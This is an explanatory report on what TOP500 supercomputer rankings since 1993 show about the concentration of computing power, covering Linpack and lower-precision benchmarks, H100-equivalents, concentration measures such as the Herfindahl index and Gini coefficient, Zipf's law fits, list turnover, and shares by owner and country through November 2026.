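# What supercomputer rankings since 1993 show about the future concentration of AI compute

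## What is the TOP500, and how is concentration of computing power measured?

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners or makers submit a result. Supercomputers are machines built for calculations far too large for an ordinary computer, and nearly all consist of thousands of processors wired together. A new edition of the ranking has come out every June and November since June 1993, making it the oldest public record of who holds large-scale computing power.

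The list ranks machines by speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers a machine completes each second. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop/s 10^12, a petaflop/s 10^15 and an exaflop/s 10^18. The first No. 1, a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, according to TOP500's history of past leaders. The No. 1 on the 68th edition, in November 2026, was LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, which ran at 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026), about 37 million times as fast as the CM-5. The 500 machines on that edition reached 19.57 exaflop/s together, and the slowest reached 2.857 petaflop/s, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the list (翁, 2026).

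A record like this can help show whether computing power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, but the answer can depend on which kind of arithmetic counts as computing power, who counts as a holder of it, and which formula measures concentration.

### Why 500 machines and one benchmark

From 1986, Hans Meuer, who ran the computing centre at the University of Mannheim in Germany, published yearly counts of the world's vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one operation to a whole row of numbers at a time. Counting worked while a few companies such as Cray and Fujitsu built all the large machines. By the early 1990s, small vector systems were on sale, and massively parallel machines, which join many ordinary processors, had begun to rival the large vector machines. *The TOP500 Project of the Universities Mannheim and Tennessee* (Meuer, 2000) explains that competition from parallel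 machines made counting only vector computers less and less meaningful, and that this was the main reason for starting the TOP500.

Meuer and Erich Strohmaier, a physicist who had just joined him, gave up trying to define a supercomputer and decided to count a fixed number of the fastest machines at a given date as supercomputers. They chose the number from a rough estimate. According to a profile of Strohmaier by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, his later employer, they knew of several hundred vector machines and were fairly sure that there were fewer than a thousand. They published the first list with Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee in *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1993) and presented it at Meuer's seminar in Mannheim. Strohmaier thought it was a one-off, but five months later he and Meuer compiled it again to see how much had changed,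 this time in a database that could track machines over the years.

Because the TOP500 selects machines by rank, the speed needed to enter the list rises as technology improves. Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, explained that the list was designed this way because processors improve so fast that any fixed speed threshold would soon admit every machine. A machine can therefore drop off the list while running as fast as before. The last machine on the June 2026 list had ranked 475th six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so faster newcomers had pushed out the ones below it. The list always holds 500 machines, whether 600 or 6,000 of that class exist.

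The editors also wanted measured speeds. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recalled in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that manufacturers' estimates were often outlandish, and that some covered systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. The list needed a single benchmark (a standard test program) so that results from different machines could be compared. Linpack, which Dongarra had introduced, had by far the most published results. The main rival, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, was a set of tests that came closer to real scientific work, but none of them had enough results to rank more than 40 percent of the systems.

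Critics have objected from the start that Linpack resembles few real programs. The editors accept this in TOP500's description of the project, writing that a rank shows only how well a machine solves one kind of equation. The objection matters less for long-run trends. Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's No. 1 machine from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding scientific computations. The prize-winning programs ran on average at half the Linpack speed of the No. 1, and their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, against 1.89 for the No. 1 machines. The ratio between the two speeds drifted only slightly, which is better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99, since any two series that grow exponentially for two decades will correlate closely.

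Strohmaier collects data from the sites that house the machines and the companies that build them, resolves any differences, and sends the draft list to reviewers. The editors may check a result, and they disqualify any machine built mainly to score well, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*. Submission is voluntary, and some owners of large machines do not take part.

### How Linpack measures speed

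Linpack gives the machine a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, written *Ax = b*, where *A* is a table of random numbers with almost no zeros. The machine solves it by a prescribed method, LU factorisation with partial pivoting, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. Whoever runs the test chooses *n*, usually large enough to fill most of the memory, and times the run. Nobody counts the operations. The speed is the formula's figure divided by the time:

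$$R = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3}{t}$$

A machine's rank depends on its Rmax, the best speed it reaches at any problem size. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives Japan's Earth Simulator, which led the list from 2002 to 2004, a problem size *n* of 1,041,216 and a speed of 35.61 teraflop/s. Its run therefore took about 7.5 × 10^17 operations and just under six hours. The formula is also the reason TOP500 bans fast algorithms such as Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Strassen's method needs fewer than (2/3)*n*³ operations, so a machine that used it would get credit for operations it had not performed.

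Rpeak, the other speed on the list, is a theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the operations each processor can complete in one clock cycle by the cycles per second and the number of processors. In June 2026 LineShine reached 80 percent of its Rpeak on Linpack, El Capitan in California 64 percent and Aurora in Illinois 51 percent. By Rpeak, El Capitan would have led LineShine, with 2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74. The editors defend Rmax on the practical ground that many new machines have been too unstable to finish a Linpack run, and the test screens these out.

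### Lower precision, AI chips and the H100-equivalent

Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, giving about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons often need that accuracy because small errors build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precision. Numbers in 16 or 8 bits take less memory and less work to process, and AI developers have moved towards these formats as chips for them appeared, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* does not allow solving the equations in low precision and then refining the answer, even to 64-bit accuracy.

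A separate test, HPL-MxP, allows lower-precision arithmetic and ranks the machines differently. On the ordinary test, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), LineShine was about a fifth faster than El Capitan in June 2026. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s, while LineShine came fourth with 7.9. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia chips, ranked 21st on the main list but seventh on HPL-MxP, where it ran 24 times as fast as on HPL. LineShine has no accelerators, the add-on chips that do most of the arithmetic in the other exaflop machines. The technology news site Tom's Hardware called it a genuine champion in 64-bit arithmetic but not a leading machine for training AI.

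AI chips are processors built for this low-precision work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, or chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI cluster is a large group of such chips with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Since the chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips:

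$$\text{H100e} = \sum_c N_c \cdot \frac{\text{peak 8-bit speed of chip } c}{\text{peak 8-bit speed of an H100}}$$

Here *N_c* is the number of chips of type *c*. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock of AI chips has passed 15 million H100e.

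An H100-equivalent is closer to Rpeak than to Rmax because it is calculated from specifications, not measured by running a program. It also measures the quantity of chips regardless of how they are connected. A hundred thousand H100e give the same total whether they are in one cluster or scattered over fifty sites, though only the cluster could use all of them for a single large training run.

### Owner, host country and user

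A machine's computing power can be attributed in at least three ways: to its owner, to the country where it stands, or to its users. Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 list, belongs to Microsoft and stands in the United States, but it is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers rent machines and may be anywhere. JUPITER, in fifth place, appears under both EuroHPC, a joint European supercomputing programme, and the German research centre at Jülich that houses it, but a tally by country credits all of it to Germany.

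The TOP500 is most informative about where supercomputers are located. Its table lists each system's country and installation site, which TOP500 calls the "customer" in its description of the columns. The table has a column for the field of application but none for the users. In AI, the owner of a chip is often not its user, because many developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore describes separate estimates of the compute that leading developers use, rather than own.

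Even when only ownership is considered, measured concentration depends on whether one counts machines or owners. *The TOP25 Supercomputer*, an early offshoot of the project, used the November 1993 list to rank whole sites. Grouping machines by owner changes the top of the June 2026 list. LineShine was the fastest machine, but El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora all belonged to laboratories of the US Department of Energy and together reached 4.17 exaflop/s, almost twice LineShine's speed and 22 percent of the list's total. The Italian energy company Eni had the sixth and eighth fastest machines, which together were faster than Aurora, in fourth place.

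### The measures

Suppose there are *n* holders, holder *i* has computing power *x_i*, and the mean holding is *x̄*. Holder *i*'s share, *s_i*, is its holding divided by the total. Shares make lists from different decades comparable because they stay the same when every machine's speed grows by the same factor. Strohmaier and Meuer also divided each machine's speed by the total for its list.

The **top-k share** adds up the *k* largest shares:

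$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k \quad \text{(largest first)}$$

It is easy to grasp, and it is blind to anything that happens within the top *k* or below them.

The **Herfindahl index** (HHI) squares every share and adds the squares:

$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Squaring the shares gives large holders most of the weight. The index equals the chance that two units of computing power picked at random belong to the same holder. With *n* equal holders, the index is 1/*n*, so its inverse, 1/HHI, is the **effective number** of holders, meaning the number of equal holders that would produce the same index.

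The **Gini coefficient** compares every holder with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

It runs from 0, when all have the same, to nearly 1, when one holder has everything.

The **mean log deviation** (MLD) averages the logarithm of the mean holding divided by each holding:

$$MLD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\bar{x}}{x_i}$$

It is 0 under equality and reacts strongly to very small holdings.

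If four holders have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the total, the top two have 70 percent. The HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which makes 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 effective holders. For the Gini, the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 points, which sum to 100. The formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 200 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.25. Adding six holders who have nothing raises the Gini to 0.70 but leaves the other measures unchanged.

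| Measure | Four holders | The same four, plus six with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 70% | 70% |
| HHI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| MLD | 0.12 | undefined |

Including the six with no computing power almost triples the Gini, to 0.70, although no computing power has changed hands. The MLD becomes undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The 0.70 is a fair measure of concentration only if the six belong in the population. Universities that want a machine but can't afford one would belong, while businesses with no use for one, such as bakeries, would not.

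The same problem arises with countries. Over its first 25 years, the list included machines from 59 countries. If those 59 had held equal shares, the Gini coefficient would have been 0 among them but 0.70 among all of the world's roughly 195 countries.

Measures can also move in opposite directions. If a fifth holder with one unit joins the original four, who have 40, 30, 20 and 10, the HHI falls slightly, to 0.29, because the original holders' shares shrink a little. But the Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.39 and the MLD from 0.12 to 0.53, because the newcomer is so small. Someone could therefore cite the same event as evidence that computing power is becoming more unequal or more widely spread.

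A Gini or an MLD computed on the TOP500 therefore describes inequality among the 500 fastest machines and leaves out all slower ones. The cutoff affects the top-k share and the HHI much less. If the November 2026 list had run to 1,000 places, the extra 500 machines, each at most as fast as the 500th, would have added at most 1.43 exaflop/s, or 7 percent, to the total. Any top-k share would have fallen by at most a fourteenth of its value, and the effective number of machines would have risen by at most about 15 percent. These bounds cover only machines too slow to qualify, not very fast machines whose owners never submitted them.

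### Two opposed expectations

One might expect computing power to become concentrated among fewer owners, because only a few governments and companies can afford the largest machines. Strohmaier and Meuer added up the computing power of each centre's machines over the first 22 lists, leaving out classified sites. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, together had about 11 percent of the total on an average list, as much as the next seven centres combined.

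The other expectation is that computing power spreads as prices fall, so that hundreds of buyers can afford in a few years what only the richest can afford today. The same 2003 paper also supports this expectation. New machines replaced about 160 of the 500 every half-year, and a machine in 100th place would drop off the list within two to three years. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, was the first machine to pass a petaflop/s, in June 2008, and the slowest machine on the November 2026 list is 2.8 times as fast.

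A given speed may become common while the leaders keep the same share of a much larger total, and a share-based measure will reflect only the leaders' share. Which matters more depends on whether a task needs a fixed amount of computing or needs to keep up with the largest machines. Speeds become common as new machines replace old ones on the list, and this replacement has slowed. In November 2026 only 27 machines were new to the list, the fewest in its history.

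## Has supercomputing power gathered in fewer machines and fewer owners?

Computing power on the TOP500 has become concentrated in far fewer machines. Half of it came from about 80 machines in 2003, 17 in November 2013 and ten in November 2026. Concentration among owners has changed less, because a few public bodies, above all the US Department of Energy, already held much of the top of the list in its first decade.

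Any ranking of the largest things is unequal, so these figures need a benchmark. Dror Feitelson, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, provided a useful one by working out how fast computing power should fall from the top of the list to the bottom.

### From doubling ranks to Zipf's law

Feitelson, in *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data* (1999), tracked individual machines as they fell down the November lists of the 1990s. The rank number of one, a 128-processor IBM SP1 at Argonne National Laboratory, doubled each year. The same was true of the other machines he checked, except for a handful at the very top. He also found that the speed needed to enter the list, that of the 500th machine, doubled each year.

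He then put the two findings together. Take the machine in 250th place. After a year its rank has doubled, so it is 500th. The entry speed has meanwhile doubled too, and the machine now sits exactly at that speed. Since the machine itself has not become any faster, it must already have been twice as fast as the 500th machine a year earlier. The machine in 125th place needs two years to fall to 500th, so it must be four times as fast as the 500th. In general, the machine at rank *r* runs at

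$$R_r = \frac{500}{r}\,R_{500}$$

A supercomputer's speed is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern that statisticians call Zipf's law. The second machine is half as fast as the first, the tenth is a tenth as fast, and the 500th is a five-hundredth as fast.

The argument holds only if newcomers enter throughout the list. If they all entered near the bottom, the machine in 125th place would not move. Feitelson compared the yearly renewal to "a perfect shuffle of old and new", and he found that about half the machines on each November list had not been there a year before.

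If Zipf's law holds, multiplying each machine's speed by its rank gives the same product all the way down the list. In 1994 and 1995 the products were nearly equal, and Feitelson called the law an excellent model for those years. From 1996 the fit got worse because machines near the bottom were faster than the law predicted. The very fastest machines were slower than predicted in every year he examined. The law requires the No. 1 machine to be 500 times as fast as the 500th, but it was about 150 times as fast in June 1993 and about 140 times as fast in November 1997.

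### What Zipf's law predicts for 500 machines

Under Zipf's law the shares depend only on the length of the list. The machine at rank *r* has a share of 1/*r* divided by the sum of all the reciprocals from 1 to 1/500, which is 6.79. The top *k* machines therefore hold

$$C_k = \frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k}{6.79}$$

The top ten have a 43 percent share (numerator 2.93), and the top 17 have 51 percent (3.44). The leader alone has 15 percent.

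To get the Gini coefficient, it helps to sort the machines from fastest to slowest, which turns the formula for it into

$$G = \frac{n+1}{n} - \frac{2\sum_r r\,x_r}{n\sum_r x_r}$$

where *x_r* is the speed at rank *r*. Zipf's law makes every product *r x_r* equal to the leader's speed, so the second term reduces to 2/6.79, or 0.294. With *n* = 500 the Gini is 1.002 − 0.294 = 0.71. The effective number of machines, the inverse of the Herfindahl index, comes to 28.

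The list follows Zipf's law when ranks and entry speeds double at the same pace, and it kept to the law for about two years. The law describes a steep but orderly list, so it is a useful baseline for spotting departures in either direction. Nothing makes it a natural or healthy state for computing power.

### A flatter list by 2003

Feitelson repeated the exercise with ten years of data in *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data* (2005) and found that the list had moved well away from Zipf's law, towards equality. He fitted a line to speed against rank on logarithmic axes, starting at 32nd place because the top of the list is too irregular. The slope for 2003 was about −0.67, compared with −1 under Zipf's law. At that slope, a machine with twice the rank number of another is 63 percent as fast, compared with 50 percent under Zipf's law.

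From 1997 to 2003, the 500th-ranked machine was catching up with the 16th. Its speed doubled every 13.5 months, compared with every 16.6 months for the 16th. Throughout those years, the 100th machine was only about three times as fast as the 500th.

Feitelson's slope, extended over the whole list, implies that the top ten machines held about 20 percent of the list's computing power in 2003 and that the Gini coefficient was about 0.45. His fit excluded the top machines, but the resulting error is probably small. Japan's top-ranked Earth Simulator was about 1.4 times as fast as the fitted line predicts, and correcting for that changes the top-ten share by only one or two percentage points.

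### The anomaly of 2013

Ten years later the TOP500 editors reported a sharp reversal. The first 17 machines on the November 2013 list held half of its total 250 petaflop/s, and the leader, China's Tianhe-2, held 14 percent by itself (TOP500, 2013). At that month's supercomputing conference, Strohmaier told a panel that the list had become "very top heavy" and that the preceding five years had seen a drastic concentration in large centres. The Gini coefficient was 0.6, and he called the trend an anomaly (CIO, 2013).

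Computing power on the list was far more concentrated than in 2003, but no more so than Zipf's law predicts. The top 17 machines held half the total, almost exactly as the law predicts, and the Gini coefficient was 0.6, well below the law's 0.71. The Gini was lower because the other 483 machines were more alike than the law predicts. The slowest ran at 118 teraflop/s, compared with a predicted 74.

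Horst Simon, another of the editors, compared the 0.6 with the Gini coefficients of national wealth and joked about the rich getting richer. The comparison is weak because a country's Gini covers everyone in it, while the TOP500 covers only the world's most powerful computers, and the Gini depends on where the list stops. A list that follows Zipf's law has a Gini of 0.71 at 500 places and 0.62 at 100.

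Nobody on the panel was sure of the cause. Strohmaier had found no major difference between governments and companies, since both were buying fewer midsized systems and putting their money into fewer, larger ones. Alfred Uhlherr, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, suggested from the audience that some owners weren't submitting their machines. He knew of organisations that did not bother to submit machines that would rank low, because a place near the bottom brings little publicity and a Linpack run is a burden. Sequoia, third on that list, needed more than 23 hours for its run. If Uhlherr is right, part of the measured concentration comes from owners of modest machines losing interest in the list, though this can't explain the speed of the leaders.

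### Steeper than Zipf's law in 2026

Concentration has risen much further. The top ten machines held 51 percent of the TOP500 list's total performance in November 2025 and 53 percent in June 2026, when LineShine arrived. That June, nine machines held half of the total of 18.74 exaflop/s. The same ten machines led the November 2026 list, with 9.86 exaflop/s between them, but their share slipped to 50 percent because the total had risen to 19.57 exaflop/s.

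The Gini coefficient for November 2026 must be between 0.78 and 0.82. The fastest 124 machines reached 17.15 exaflop/s together, which leaves 2.42 exaflop/s for the other 376. Each of those ran at between 2.857 petaflop/s, the speed of the 500th machine, and 18.4 petaflop/s, the speed of the 124th. The lower Gini assumes that all 376 were equally fast, and the higher one assumes that they were as unequal as those limits allow.

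| | No. 1 ÷ No. 500 | Top ten's share | Machines holding half | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law | 500 | 43% | 17 | 0.71 |
| November 2003 (from Feitelson's slope) | about 90 | about 20% | about 80 | about 0.45 |
| November 2013 | 287 | 45% | 17 | 0.6 |
| November 2026 | 770 | 50% | 10 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Computing power in the TOP500 used to be spread more evenly than Zipf's law predicts, and is now spread less evenly. The 100th machine is eight times as fast as the 500th, up from three times when Feitelson studied the list. Zipf's law predicts five times. The top 100 machines hold 85 percent of the list's total computing power, compared with 76 percent under Zipf's law.

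The increase came from the machines just behind the leader. Those in second to tenth place held 31 percent of the total in 2013 and hold 39 percent now. The leader, LineShine, had 11 percent in November 2026, less than Tianhe-2 had in 2013 and less than the 15 percent that Zipf's law predicts for the top machine. Measured by the Herfindahl index, the list has an effective number of about 27 machines, close to the 28 of Zipf's law, because the index depends mostly on the top few machines, and how far the lower 400 have fallen behind barely affects it.

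Changes from one list to the next are much less informative. LineShine and Eni's new machine HPC7 supplied about three quarters of the 3.75 exaflop/s increase in the total in the first half of 2026, and the top-ten share rose. In the second half, no new machine reached the top ten, and the top-ten share fell again. Tianhe-2's share also fell, from 15 percent in June 2013 to 11 percent in November 2014, even though it stayed at No. 1, as the total grew to 309 petaflop/s (TOP500, *November 2014*, 2014).

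### Slower turnover

Strohmaier and colleagues found that until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines on an average list were new, and the average machine had been running for 1.26 years. Since then, the number of new machines per list has dropped to a fraction of what it was.

| List | New machines |
|---|---|
| Average until 2012 | about 190 |
| June 2013 | at least 178 |
| November 2013 | at least 137 |
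| November 2014 | at least 78 |
| June 2022 | 39 |
| June 2025 | at least 44 |
| November 2025 | 45 |
| November 2026 | 27 |

The minimum figures come from the previous rank of the machine now in last place, which TOP500 publishes with each list. In November 2014 that machine had been 422nd on the previous list, so the 78 machines below it had dropped out and at least 78 others had come in. TOP500 called this the lowest turnover in two decades. The counts for June 2022 and November 2025 are from the news sites ServeTheHome (2022) and The Next Platform (2025). ServeTheHome recalled that around 2018 more than a quarter of the machines still changed with each new list, so the decline was not steady.

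With 190 newcomers per list, a machine stays on the list for an average of 2.6 editions, or 1.3 years. With 27, it would stay for more than nine years. The number of newcomers may recover, but leading machines are already falling more slowly than Feitelson's rule predicts, which is that a machine's rank number doubles each year. Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, China, last held first place in November 2017. Doubling would have put it past 500th place by November 2026, but it was 30th. Feitelson exempted the very top from his rule, so LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy are a fairer test. They ranked ninth and tenth in November 2025 and 11th and 13th a year later, when doubling would have put them 18th and 20th.

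The cause of the drop is less clear. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low of November 2026 to AI data centres buying up new hardware. That may well explain the last few lists, because the largest cloud companies are buying the same accelerators that supercomputer builders want, but it can't explain the whole decline. Turnover had already reached a two-decade low in 2014, and the June 2022 list, with 39 newcomers, came out before ChatGPT. The pandemic probably explains some of the low numbers around 2020, but ServeTheHome pointed out that June 2022 was worse than November 2020, after a recovery in between.

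### Slower growth, and how the top pulls away

Growth in speed had begun to slow a few years before turnover did. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the speeds of the first, last and average machines. Until 2008, all three grew by a factor of 1.91 a year. After that, the last machine's speed grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, and growth in the average speed slowed similarly from 2013. At the old rate, speed increases roughly 1,000-fold in 11 years, compared with roughly 100-fold at the new rate.

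They traced the change to the size of the machines. Among new systems without accelerators or other special processors, the speed of each processor socket (the slot that holds one processor chip) rose by a factor of 1.45 a year throughout. The number of sockets per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year at first, then by only 1.07. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87 for the earlier period and 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55 for the later one, close to the growth rate in each period.

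Growth has since slowed more at the bottom of the list than at the top. From November 2014 to November 2026, the entry speed rose from 153 teraflop/s to 2.857 petaflop/s, a factor of 1.28 a year, while the speed of the No. 1 machine and the total for the list both grew by a factor of about 1.41 a year. The No. 1 machine went from 221 to 770 times as fast as the last machine. Feitelson saw the reverse between 1997 and 2003.

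Feitelson's argument also links turnover to steepness, once it no longer assumes that everything doubles. Suppose a machine's rank grows by a factor *m* each year and the entry speed by a factor *g*. The machine at rank *r* then takes ln(500/*r*)/ln *m* years to reach 500th place, and its speed must equal the entry speed at that time. Hence

$$R_r = R_{500}\left(\frac{500}{r}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\ln g}{\ln m}$$

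With *m* = *g* = 2, the exponent *a* is 1, which is Zipf's law. Around 2003, about 300 of the 500 machines were new each year, so the machine in 200th place fell to 500th within a year and *m* was 2.5. The entry speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, so *g* was 1.85. These values give *a* = 0.67, the same as the slope Feitelson measured directly.

The calculation can be reversed to estimate *m* for November 2026. An eightfold gap in speed between the 100th and the 500th machine corresponds to an exponent of 1.3. With the entry speed growing by a factor of 1.28 a year, *m* is about 1.2, so a typical machine's rank number rises by about a fifth each year, whereas it once doubled. LUMI's fall from ninth to 11th raised its rank number by 22 percent. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes a steady state and the list is still changing.

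When hundreds of new midsized machines join the list every half-year, the entry speed rises quickly. When those purchases fall sharply, older midsized machines stay on the list and the entry speed rises slowly, while a few buyers at the top keep ordering machines several times larger than their last. Strohmaier described an early stage of this in 2013, when he observed that governments and companies alike were buying fewer midsized systems.

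In November 2026, for example, the total grew by 0.83 exaflop/s. Two newcomers, HANGANG at South Korea's KISTI supercomputing centre and Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, added 0.56 exaflop/s, so the other 25 newcomers accounted for little of the growth.

### From machines to owners

Concentration is higher when machines are grouped by owner, because some owners have many. In November 2026, the Department of Energy had 14 of the top 124 machines, from El Capitan in second place to a cluster at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 123rd, with a combined 4.99 exaflop/s. The department's three largest machines had 21 percent of the list's total, down from 22 percent in June.

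| Owner | Exaflop/s | Share of the list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | 4.99 | 25% |
| National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | 2.20 | 11% |
| EuroHPC | 2.05 | 10% |
| Eni | 1.08 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 0.69 | 4% |
| RIKEN (Japan) | 0.52 | 3% |

The four largest owners hold more than half of the total, and their shares would be slightly higher if they also own machines ranked below 124th. The effective number of owners is about ten, compared with 27 for machines. Counting EuroHPC as one owner is debatable because it shares its machines with the centres that house them. Treating each host centre as a separate owner raises the effective number only to about 11, because the Department of Energy dominates the index either way.

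Ownership at the very top has changed less than these figures might suggest. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories averaged about 11 percent of the total over the first 22 lists and still had 11 percent in November 2026. Their share once matched that of the next seven centres combined, but Shenzhen now comes within a fraction of a percentage point of it with one machine.

### Research centres, universities, companies and governments

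TOP500 assigns each machine to a sector. Feitelson found that industrial and government machines were mostly in the bottom half of the list in 1994, but by 1998 they dominated all of it except the top fifth, where research centres and universities still led. Industry's share of the machines doubled from the mid-1990s to a peak of just over 52 percent in 2001, then fell ten points over the next two years. Its share of the computing power was much lower, at 27 percent in 2003, because companies bought smaller machines.

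The top of the list still belongs mostly to research centres. In the June 2026 data of Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), 11 of the first 19 machines are labelled "research", and those 11 had 49 percent of the computing power on the whole list. The first 19 also included four industrial machines with 9 percent and two academic ones with 2 percent. The labels are of limited use for tracking governments or AI companies, because El Capitan, at a nuclear weapons laboratory, counts as research, and Nebius and Core42, which rent out AI computing, come under "others".

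Sorting the November 2026 machines by the owner's name avoids that problem. Companies, including state-controlled ones such as Brazil's Petrobras, own 44 of the top 100 machines and 26 percent of those machines' computing power. Companies were scarce in the top 100 in the 1990s, and they now own three of the ten fastest machines. Feitelson found similar proportions in 2003, about 42 percent of the machines and 27 percent of the power, but for the whole list of 500.

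### Owners within a factor of ten of the leader

Some computing jobs need one very large machine, however much computing power exists in total. For those jobs, counting the machines at least a tenth as fast as the leader, and then their owners, is more useful than measuring shares of total computing power. If speeds followed Zipf's law, there would be ten such machines, because the tenth-ranked machine would be a tenth as fast as the first.

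| List | Leader | Machines within a factor of ten | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 (from Feitelson's slope) | Earth Simulator | about 19 | not estimated |
| November 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 9 | 6 |
| November 2025 | El Capitan | 13 | 8 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 12 | 7 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 14 | 8 |

In June 2026 the twelve machines were LineShine, three from the Department of Energy, three from EuroHPC, two from Eni, and one each from Microsoft, RIKEN and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. HANGANG and Lux joined them in November, though Lux qualified by less than half a percent.

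Between 2013 and 2026 the Gini coefficient rose from 0.6 to about 0.8, while the number of owners within reach of the leader rose slightly. The Gini rose largely because hundreds of smaller machines dropped further behind, which matters a great deal to their owners but hardly affects who can run the largest jobs.

The count is sensitive to a single machine. Without LineShine, the November 2026 threshold would be a tenth of El Capitan's speed, and 16 machines with nine owners would meet it. The count also excludes owners who never submit a result.

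The mix of owners within a factor of ten of the fastest machine has changed more than their number. In 2013 they were the Department of Energy, RIKEN, the Swiss centre, the University of Texas, the Jülich research centre in Germany and the Chinese operators of Tianhe-2. None was a company. The group now includes Eni and Microsoft but no university. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI missed the November 2026 threshold by 1.5 percent. The University of Texas had the world's seventh fastest machine in 2013, Stampede, but its newer machine, Horizon, runs at 6 percent of LineShine's speed.

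## How have countries' shares of supercomputing moved since 1993?

Countries' positions on the TOP500 have changed much more than the concentration of computing power among them. China went from no machines in June 1993 to 227 in November 2019, then down to 18 in November 2026. Japan has had the world's fastest machine in four decades, each time for a few years at most. Yet the effective number of countries on the list, the inverse of the Herfindahl index, was 3.6 in 2013 and 3.2 in 2023.

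### Shares and machine counts

The table gives each country's share of the list's total Rmax, with its number of machines in brackets. Dashes mark missing figures, including every country's total Rmax for 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008. TOP500 credits a machine to the country where it is located, regardless of who paid for it.

| List | United States | Japan | China | Germany | France | United Kingdom | All others |
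|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | – (232) | – | 0% (0) | – | – | – | – |
| 1998, 2003, 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| November 2013 | 47.3% (264) | 9.0% (28) | 19.4% (63) | 5.5% (20) | 3.8% (22) | 3.6% (23) | 11.4% (80) |
| November 2019 | 37.8% (118) | – (29) | 31.9% (227) | – (16) | – (18) | – (11) | – (81) |
| 2023 | 53.9% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| June 2026 | ≥ 30.2% (162) | ≥ 4.4% (44) | ≥ 12.6% (30) | ≥ 6.0% (41) | – | ≥ 1.1% | – |
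| November 2026 | – (163) | – | ≥ 11.9% (18) | – | – | – | – |

The rows differ in quality. The 1993 count comes from Data Center Knowledge's *America's Supercomputer Might Continues Shrinking*, which gives each region's share of machines. The 2013 row is the most complete, because Johnson (2014), a consultant writing on TOP500's site, added up the machines country by country. The 2019 figures come from the technology site CDRinfo's report on that November's list. The only national totals for 2023 are in an unofficial chart, *Global Supercomputer Benchmark Score Rankings (1993 to 2023)*. It covers 20 countries, so dividing by the sum of their totals makes every share slightly too high.

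The 2026 shares are minimums. Each is calculated by adding the speeds of a country's fastest known machines and counting its other machines at the speed needed to enter the list, which was 2.66 petaflop/s in June. The machine counts come from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) and, for November, from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

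The minimum is probably far too low for the United States. Seven American machines in the June 2026 top 20 had 5.26 exaflop/s, or 28 percent of the list's total performance. If the other 155 American machines were as fast as the average machine outside the top 20, the American share was about 40 percent. That would be lower than in 2023 but in line with 2019. The American lead is larger in AI clusters, where *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put US capacity in March 2025 at almost nine times China's and 17 times the European Union's.

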